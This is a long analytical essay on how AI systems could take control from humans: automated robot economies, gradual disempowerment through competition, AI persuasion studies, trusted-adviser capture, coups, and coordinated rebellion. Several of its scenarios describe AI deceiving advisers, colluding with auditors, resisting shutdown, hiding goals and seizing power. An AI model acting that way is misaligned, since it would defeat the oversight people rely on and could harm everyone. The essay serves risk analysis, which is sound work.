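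New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The present supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them. These forecasts assume that people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots.

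### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a much faster build-up. In 2028, the United States and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives most of the usual rules. Each government fears the other's weapons, and its AI encourages that fear. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work in the zones for very high pay. The AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more capacity, and by the end of the year they are producing a million robots a month.

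That is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids after three years of expansion. Production is higher in the scenario because superintelligences design the robots and manage the work, which Denain and Rivière don't try to model. The definition of a robot also matters, because manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

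In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a single successor that serves both their misaligned goals. Humans believe it will serve both countries. They allow new zones around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and a few months later it kills nearly everyone.

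In the AXRP interview, Filan asked Lifland why a superintelligence would wait two years after humans had lost control. Lifland said that the AI would lose very little by waiting and could use the time to make very sure it could survive without people. The main risk would be that humans took back control, which the AI would consider extremely unlikely. A natural disaster such as a solar flare might also interfere. Each year of delay would put a few more galaxies out of the AI's reach, but Lifland considers this a tiny fraction of what it could eventually have, though some people think the loss would make it hurry.

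It makes sense for the AI to be confident of its control but unsure it could survive without humans if an AI can win over a government with good advice in a few months, while power stations and chip plants take years to build. Lifland admitted that this combination might seem odd, and said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

Two years is still very short. If the number of robots doubled every year, 50,000 would become only 200,000 in that time. The AI in the scenario can move faster because people convert existing factories and supply materials and labour from the rest of the economy. Without their help, the delay would probably have to be much longer.

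### Why people might build it anyway

Shortages of raw materials probably wouldn't stop the build-up. Mining accounts for about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would then lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

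Chips are a more serious obstacle. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it relies on thousands of specialised suppliers. An AI would have to learn to do all of that work or find a substitute for it. Binder argues that a few jobs machines can't do would matter less than one might expect, because people freed from other jobs could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Moving workers works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but much less well for jobs that require years of experience in a chip plant, and it leaves the AI dependent on people.

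An escaped AI that was trying to hide could not build thousands of factories and power stations, because governments would notice them and could refuse permits. But an AI that people trusted could build openly, because its robots would make money for their owners. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. Any country that banned such robots would lose the profits to other countries.

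A country that delayed automation would also risk falling behind militarily. If output doubles every year, a rival that starts two years earlier would have four times its production. Both motives are already visible. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to its industrial policy, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Counterpoint Research reports that the American companies Tesla and Figure AI plan to use robots on their own production lines.

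Profit and rivalry give people reasons to build the robots, but not to let one AI control them all. Factory owners could use models from several developers and keep a manual power switch. A misaligned AI would then command only some of the robots, and people could use the others against it. In *AI 2027*, the AIs avoid this problem by making a deal with each other after both governments come to rely on their advice. If the number of robots took three years to double, a misaligned AI would have to hide its goals for well over a decade while people built what it needed.

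## Losing control through economic competition

Some researchers think humans could lose control by adopting profitable AI systems one after another, each time for a good reason. People would hand over decisions to AI because those who refused would lose business, elections or wars to those who didn't. No AI would have to trick people, hide its goals, break into anything or even seek power.

### Why a company might stop checking

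Suppose two wholesalers sell the same goods for $100 a crate. Each crate costs them $95, including $3 for staff who check the purchases and prices an AI system proposes. If one wholesaler dismisses its checkers, its costs fall to $92, so it can charge $94 and still make $2. At that price, the other wholesaler loses $1 on every crate. It can dismiss its own checkers, find customers who will pay extra for human judgement, or close.

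The result depends on how much money the checkers save. If they were catching mistakes that would otherwise cost $4 a crate, the wholesaler that dismissed them would have costs of $96 and would be the one at a disadvantage. Competition therefore protects human oversight as long as people catch enough expensive errors. As AI improves, they will probably catch fewer. Checking also gets more expensive as the work speeds up. If each decision takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers for 1,000 decisions a day and about 208 for 10,000.

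The wholesaler's accounts also leave out mistakes it doesn't have to pay for. If the system misleads customers and nobody finds out, the employee who would have objected appears in them only as an expense.

A law that required checking would put the two companies back on equal terms and cost customers a few dollars a crate, but it wouldn't apply to a foreign competitor. Defence ministries have a harder version of this problem. A ministry whose officers approve every drone strike may lose to one whose drones strike without approval, and only a treaty could bind both.

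### Targets that drift away from what people want

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins part 1 of *What failure looks like* (2019) by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps Bob much less in deciding whether he should vote for Alice, because nobody can score his answer. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion faster than understanding.

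Targets that are easy to measure work reasonably well at first. Companies make profits by selling things people want, and police forces reduce complaints by reducing crime. But a powerful enough system will find other ways to improve the same measures. It can raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators, or reduce complaints by making people afraid to complain. Advisers may convince investors who want to change the world that their money is doing so when it isn't.

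For a while, people notice and correct these failures. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, so developers penalise the AI whenever someone later corrects an audit. They also audit the auditors and add more cameras. Each repair works, but the system becomes too complicated for people to understand, and AI systems start designing the repairs. Human chief executives mainly decide how to delegate, and AI assistants supply their talking points. People could still shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

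The 2019 story may end without people ever agreeing that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer. By the end of the 2021 story, the machines have disabled or replaced the sensors that people rely on, so every report looks perfect, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

In Christiano's later story, alignment is harder and society handles AI more competently than he expects. The world goes from slightly strange to transformed in about three years. He thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the underlying problem. Both stories assume that people keep fixing particular failures without learning how to train systems that report honestly. If people learned this from the fixes, the drift could stop.

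Once people have delegated most work to AI systems, they might be unable to reverse the decision. In an interview for AXRP (2021), Christiano compared widespread delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the new workforce could stop anyone who tried to dismiss it.

### Companies that mostly trade with each other

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, tells a story with even cruder targets in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies begin selling an assistant that studies a business's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work, and businesses that don't use it fall behind. The most automated businesses, in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade more and more with each other. They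 form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run without outside input.

Banks are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Courts do little to help because antitrust cases depend on harm to consumers, and goods are cheaper than ever. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the companies' factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

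Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, some banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and those countries' economies boom. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing or closing one company might likewise make little difference, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align the individual systems.

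Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the shareholders get nothing. An automated company that served its owners could join the same trading network, produce just as efficiently and give them the proceeds. Looking after people would cost something, but perhaps not much. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share will have shrunk by only about a third.

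Critch replied that humans would gradually lose control as companies tried to move faster. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them, even though it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every company's board would like the others to stop skipping these meetings, but nobody manages to arrange it.

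Small losses of this kind can add up. If each handover preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, and nobody corrected the errors along the way, 10,000 handovers would preserve only 37%. Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch is about whether anyone would correct them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to culture and government. It points out that people influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because those institutions need them. A government that ruins its citizens loses taxpayers and soldiers, whatever its constitution allows. No modern society has been able to do without its people, so it is easy to overlook how much being needed protects them.

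Companies need people both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. This could begin before AI can replace them, because workers and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to have soon.

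Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed the communities that held it would eventually run out of believers. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good. As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the coverage became training data for later models. Unrelated models can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually train their models not to do this.

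States need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries that live mainly on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse orders that AI systems might obey.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to protect people from a bad economy, or on public opinion to restrain a bad government, can make things worse. Suppose AI replaces many workers and the companies that own it become very rich. They spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Regulation becomes looser and the public more favourable, so the companies replace workers faster.

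The people who have lost their jobs then ask the government for help, and it taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but the government now gets its revenue from AI companies instead of its citizens' taxes, and the citizens depend on its payments. If it later treats them badly, they have less leverage over it.

People could still protest or vote for someone else. But AI produces much of what they read and watch, and may be good at changing their minds. If they ask the government to regulate this material, it gains more power over what they learn about the government itself. Each solution relies on another institution that also depends less and less on people.

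The same connections could work in people's favour, since a government that still answers to voters could regulate companies before they become too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the connections can help or harm, but they expect harm, mainly because companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to replace people with AI. They describe a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but no longer have much influence, and a severe one, in which people can't afford food or energy even though the economy is booming. They think the severe outcome could lead to extinction.

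### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) argues that conflict is missing from the accounts given by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh's *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights. None of these would destroy society by itself, but together they could weaken it so much that one further shock caused an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse would be an AI takeover only if AI systems were in charge afterwards.

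According to Jedlička, both accounts describe feedback that makes the harms worse and ignore feedback that would slow them down. People who lose their jobs or their freedom tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

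Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so AI might spread differently in each. If warnings convince enough people that AI is about to take control, the public may force governments to change course long before AI can do so. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity".

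The researchers Jedlička criticises don't appear to have replied directly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates some of these objections. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their wealth to influence the people who might stop them, and expect countries that hold back to fall behind. They also think AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it became a threat. Jedlička finds it implausible that this would keep people passive.

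Past resistance to automation has had mixed results. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the machine-breakers, and the mills kept mechanising. The screenwriters won limits on AI, but the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work a machine can do equally well would have much less effect, so resistance is more likely to succeed early. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any sudden unrest. The critique gives good reasons to expect a more violent and uneven process than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not to expect humans to win.

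### Owners, voters and the gains from AI

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Davidson points out that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies, land and machines, and could have AI invest for them. Competition gives owners a reason to let AI run their businesses, but not to let it keep the profits. Even if AIs did earn wages, competition among their many copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

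On this view, people could be much better off with a small share of a huge economy. If the economy grew 100-fold and people's share of its income fell from 100% to 5%, they would still have five times as much income as before. But they might not be able to buy what they needed. If AI companies' demand for land and energy made both ten times as expensive relative to everything else, people could afford only half as much of them as before, although they could afford far more films and medicine.

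Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who have considered whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property.

Kulveit has also replied to Davidson that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed their labour. People also don't always control money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, but the King has very little say in how the government spends what it collects.

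Davidson finds it even harder to see how the people running the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. There are perhaps a few dozen of them. If their AI systems were honest, these people would get plenty of warning, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in response to Critch. The United States, its main allies and China account for about two fifths of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries over dangers much less serious than extinction.

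Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much leaders control. The person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they direct it, and its AI systems might be loyal to the institution rather than to its leader. The British monarchy is a mixed precedent for losing power quietly. Parliament had Charles I beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. But no monarch has refused to approve an Act of Parliament since 1708. Monarchs still have that power on paper, and nobody had to fight a war to stop them from using it.

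Voters are in a weaker position than leaders. Davidson agrees that a state has less reason to serve its citizens when it doesn't need their labour, and expects this to concentrate power among owners, executives and officials. Those people might treat everyone else badly, but humans would still be in charge.

Davidson's other main argument is that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond once it starts, when they will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. This is a reasonable argument for not trying to solve everything now, but it assumes people can still act once they understand the problem. In Christiano's stories they understand it fairly well and carry on anyway, because stopping alone would put them at too great a disadvantage.

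### Whether this is takeover by a misaligned AI

Of the scenarios in which humans lose control through economic competition, the one in *What failure looks like* best fits the description of a takeover by misaligned AI. Its AI systems pursue scores that nobody would choose as a guide to humanity's future, and those scores end up determining that future, even though no system seizes power.

The production web is a more debatable case of misalignment. Christiano thinks an AI chief executive that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and emphasises that each board accepted the loss of control because of what other companies were doing. Christiano's view implies that the most useful remedy is better alignment of each system, while Critch's implies that companies and countries also need ways to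 agree on limits.

Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI did what it was asked. One of them, David Duvenaud, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that a perfectly loyal AI doesn't free its user from a race to the bottom. It might honestly advise its user to delegate more, because everyone else is doing so.

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or extreme concentration of power. Kulveit responds that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would prevent gradual disempowerment, but one that did what its developer wanted, and handled conflicts between those wishes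 reasonably well, might not.

This route seems to need AI that is good enough for people to keep using but not good enough to look after their interests. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were honest and capable, they should make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI. The middle state could last if customers preferred flattering AI to truthful AI, because developers would then have little reason to use an alignment solution even if they had one.

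A world run by profit-seeking systems could reasonably count as an AI takeover even if every shareholder had asked for profit, since hardly anyone wants profit to decide everything. It wouldn't count if a few hundred owners could still overrule the systems. Competition could also help a misaligned AI with plans of its own, because people would already have put it in charge of companies and ministries, and it would have much less left to take over.

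### How much people have delegated so far

The most visible new form of delegation in 2026 is the personal agent, an AI system that acts through its user's accounts. Sign-up numbers don't show how often people use their agent, how much it spends or how often it asks before acting. Someone who lets an agent book a dentist's appointment has given up very little, and can disconnect it if it does a bad job. By contrast, the scenarios that Christiano, Critch and Kulveit describe all depend on delegation that people would lose too much by reversing.

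Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measurements, including the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its role in writing laws. We could learn almost nothing about AI's role in corporate decisions or lawmaking from the number of personal agents, even if it were very large. Google DeepMind's figure for how many of its code changes still need a human is closer to the measurements they suggest. The company has every reason to automate, yet people were still involved in most of the work there in October 2026.

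## Persuasion, politics and human allies

People still command armies, approve budgets and control access to data centres, so a misaligned AI could gain power by getting some of them to act on its behalf. It might win over the public, advise or deceive leaders, pay or blackmail helpers, or back one group of people against another. Human allies could also keep running the power stations it depends on, so the AI would not need robots or new weapons at first.

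TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, includes a scenario called *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*. In it, an AI combines persuasive communication, tricks aimed at particular people, and long-term planning. The site presents this as one of many possible paths, and claims only that it becomes possible once AI has the necessary capabilities. Persuasion is probably the easiest of these capabilities to measure, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people.

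### How well AI persuades in tests

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. An average set-up moved the rating 9.4 points compared with no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. For one of the models, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

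The models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times the training compute added only about 1.6 points. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were false, compared with an average of 16%.

People can argue with facts too, but not as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, yet AI moved people 4.6 points further. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed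 and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, and their suspicions that a persuader was lying had almost nothing to do with how many of the claims were false.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

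### From shifted opinions to power

Researchers paid these people to talk about politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. Another experiment found that AI could change how voters rated candidates, but Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effect might not occur in a real campaign because the participants had known the AI would try to persuade them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote, though the estimate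 for the vote was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A single open argument with a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The secret persuader seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features that nudged people towards talking about the economy. Participants whose habits gave it more chances were no more persuaded. Its users also found their assistant slightly more biased than other participants found theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

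A misaligned AI might be more skilful than this assistant, which had been given a different instruction but no special training in persuasion. But rival campaigns would have chatbots too, and the AI would still have to get people's attention. If 5% of voters had one open argument with a chatbot, and each argument had the full 21-point effect, the result of a vote held that day would move by about one point. The result of a vote held a few months later would probably move by much less.

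Even a large shift in public opinion would leave an AI far from controlling a country. Voters choose between human candidates, and the winner still has to deal with courts, a legislature and the next election. An army is even harder to win over. Agreeing with a chatbot about taxes won't lead a soldier to join a coup. Soldiers take orders from officers they know, and they risk prison if they mutiny.

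No researchers have asked people to do anything comparable in an experiment, but some have measured small political acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the proportion who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting signatures. An AI may therefore be better at mobilising an existing movement than at creating one.

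In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that AI will change election results much in the near future and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. That loss of trust could help a misaligned AI, because fewer people would believe officials who discovered what it was doing and warned the public.

### The trusted adviser

An AI might not need to persuade many people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes a hypothetical AI that tries to make a busy politician distrust a longtime human adviser. The AI has usually been right. When the politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it claims that the adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think tank's report and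 a flood of emails from voters seem to confirm this, but both trace back to the AI. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

An AI that advises a politician has months to persuade them, a record of good advice, and control over much of what they read. It can also choose when to mislead them, so a few false claims among thousands of true ones might be enough. The effect of a single conversation fades, but that matters much less when the AI talks to the politician every day.

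The same kind of trust could give an AI control of an institution. Suppose a minister who runs a large agency starts using an AI to summarise reports. The summaries are good, so the minister asks it to sort incoming messages and recommend which ones need action. The AI now has a lot of influence over what the minister knows. When jobs open up, it recommends capable people who happen to trust AI advice. It reports real mistakes by officials who distrust it, but not similar mistakes by others.

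Then the agency has to cut its budget and replaces many of its analysts with copies of the same model. The remaining staff can't check all the work. The AI may never have lied, but eventually the minister, who still signs every order, has no independent way to judge any of them, and the agency would stop functioning if anyone switched the AI off.

This could fail at many points. Early on, the minister still hears from other people, and an official passed over for promotion might complain to a journalist. An auditor could compare the AI's advice with that of another company's model. A new minister might bring in a different system. Even if everything worked, the AI would control only one agency, whose money and legal powers came from elsewhere. The AI would do much better if the people who supplied those also took its advice, which is why officials' reliance on one company's AI would help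 it so much.

One commenter on the essay objects that politicians already have misaligned advisers, since human experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, and that democracies have survived this. The author replies that, unlike an AI, those experts couldn't influence so many decision-makers at once or stand between them and nearly everything they read. The commenter then agrees that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI that was much better at strategy than they were, but considers this a problem of competence rather than persuasion.

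The commenter seems right about this, so the persuasion experiments are a poor guide to the danger. They measure whether a stranger's argument changes someone's mind, rather than whether a leader stops checking advice that is nearly always good.

Another commenter cites a British case from the same winter. Police barred Israeli football fans from a match, partly because an AI tool had made up an earlier visit by their team. The false claim influenced an official decision even though nobody had set out to deceive the police. But people outside the force checked the claim, and the police chief left the job. A misaligned adviser would have to avoid this sort of scrutiny for much longer, on far more important decisions.

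### Paid, blackmailed and unwitting helpers

An AI with money could hire people. Someone who rents a building or delivers equipment for an online client may never learn that the client is an AI. AI agents can already pose as people. One used fake accounts to do so in the July 2026 incident, though it didn't achieve its goal.

Money can also buy people in important positions. Such bribery can severely damage an institution without giving the briber control of it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and received about $2.5 million over nine years. His information led to the deaths of about ten people who had been spying for the United States. But Moscow never controlled the CIA through Ames, and his extravagant spending helped investigators catch him.

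Blackmail costs less, but it gives the victim a strong reason to want the blackmailer gone. Every helper who knows about the scheme also makes it harder to keep secret. If each had an independent 2% chance of exposing it in any month, three helpers would have about an even chance of keeping the secret for a year, and twenty would have less than a 1% chance. An AI would therefore do better with a few very useful accomplices, or with many people who don't know what they are part of.

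### AI-enabled coups

A leader who wanted to seize power illegally could be a far more useful ally to a misaligned AI than a hired helper. In their 2025 Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how such a person might use AI. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

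Coup plotters have always depended on other people's cooperation. In August 1991, the Soviet vice-president, defence minister and KGB chief tried to take over the government. They gave up within three days, partly because troops wouldn't attack the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that robot soldiers and AI officials that obeyed only the plotters would remove this obstacle.

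Someone inside an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If the model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems used by the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models trained to show a behaviour only when a particular signal appears.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access, where a few people might control the only AI systems that are far better than human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

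The report ends its summary with a story set in 2030. The US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project, and Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only him. An AI adviser that only Reeves can use recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Security tests fail to detect this loyalty, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

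Davidson argues that an AI could take over through largely the same mechanisms. If the adviser in the story were misaligned, it could have the AI workforce make the new systems loyal to itself, and Reeves might learn of this only when the robots stopped obeying him. By then he would have removed the people who could have stopped either of them. Many safeguards would help against both dangers, including testing for hidden goals, protecting the training process from tampering, and being open about what the systems can do.

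The main difference is legal standing. Officials have a duty to obey a president's lawful orders, banks release money on a minister's authority, and foreign governments know whom to call. An AI has no such authority. Until it controlled enough machines to manage without human cooperation, it would need a front person to give its orders, or people who willingly followed its advice. A front person can die, lose office or have second thoughts, and one who discovers they are a figurehead may try to get rid of the AI.

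An AI would have some advantages over a human plotter. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty deliberately, and colleagues might notice, whereas a misaligned goal could arise in training unintentionally. A plotter also has to tell an AI what to do, which may leave a record and gives a well-behaved AI the chance to refuse. Davidson's comparison is therefore strongest once machines have replaced soldiers and officials, and weaker while power still depends on who people think has the right to give orders.

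### The conquistadors and their allies

An AI that backed one side in a human conflict could gain an army and a leader with legal standing. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) looks at three small forces that won great power about 500 years ago with a lot of help from local people.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He made the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against opponents who had more cannons.

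Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a much larger society with only moderately better technology and diplomacy, even if the force knows little about that society at first and is divided by infighting. An AI takeover might therefore begin as a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and by the end the advisers would be the real rulers, with obedient humans to put down everyone else's rebellions.

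Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox struck Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Afonso won without the help of plague or civil war, which supports Kokotajlo's revised view. But Afonso wanted ports, which are much easier to hold than an empire. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, part of a history textbook, lists several causes that historians emphasise, including the Spaniards' boldness, guns and horses, and the divisions within both empires.

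Some conquistadors failed spectacularly, although Kokotajlo denies that there were many failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico alive. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. The three successes show that a small force can win, but we can't infer from them how often one will.

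An AI would also face a better-informed opponent. The peoples of Mexico had no experience of Spanish rule, while people today have spent decades reading about machines taking over. They might still accept an AI as a tool, though they would never accept it as an ally. Spain could send its conquerors more ships and settlers, whereas an AI might depend for electricity and chips on the people it was trying to rule. Conquest was also slow, and the last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

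Cortés's local allies could probably have destroyed his small Spanish force. But the Tlaxcalans, his most important allies, had long been at war with the Aztecs, and Cortés was helping them win. A government losing a war might accept an AI's help for much the same reason, and put off worrying about the AI until the war was over.

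## Many deployed AI systems turning against humans together

By the time an AI system could defeat a government, many other AI systems would probably be working in banks, power companies and armed forces. A single system that turned against humans would have to get past all of them. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes how the systems that should stop a takeover could join it instead.

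### From useful service to a joint takeover

Training reinforces whatever scores well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will score well, because good work earns it more responsibility. Developers who judge only its results can't distinguish it from one that shares their goals. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such influence-seeking systems. Training changes a model in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to fake one. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

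At first, these systems gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money or a law-enforcement system resists being switched off. People fix each problem and keep handing over work, until society could no longer recover if many systems failed at once. After that point, some systems may gain more by causing a catastrophe than by continuing to cooperate.

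Christiano expects humans to lose control of AI systems during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems would fail simply because conditions no longer resembled their training. Those failures would worsen the crisis, leading more systems to fail and frightened people to make mistakes. The crisis would leave behind powerful AI systems that nobody could remove. Humans could also lose control quietly. A general might give an order that the automated forces ignore, and the government might then find that the systems it would use to respond ignore its orders too.

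The story is vague about how much the AI systems would need to control. If payments and deliveries failed while humans still controlled the army and the power stations, many people might die, but society could probably recover.

### Why one rogue system is less of a threat

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano calls this kind of scenario the most likely path to catastrophe. He imagines AI systems running warehouses and data centres, writing most code, making most trades and fighting any war. Hardly any humans understand the details, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. By then, people would depend on these systems too heavily to stop using them.

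When many AI systems are deployed, one that misbehaves usually isn't a serious problem, because the others would oppose or report it. A misaligned system that understands this will behave well. But once the systems could take over by acting together, they all have that option at the same time, and the same reasoning about their chances of success that kept them obedient could lead them all to rebel.

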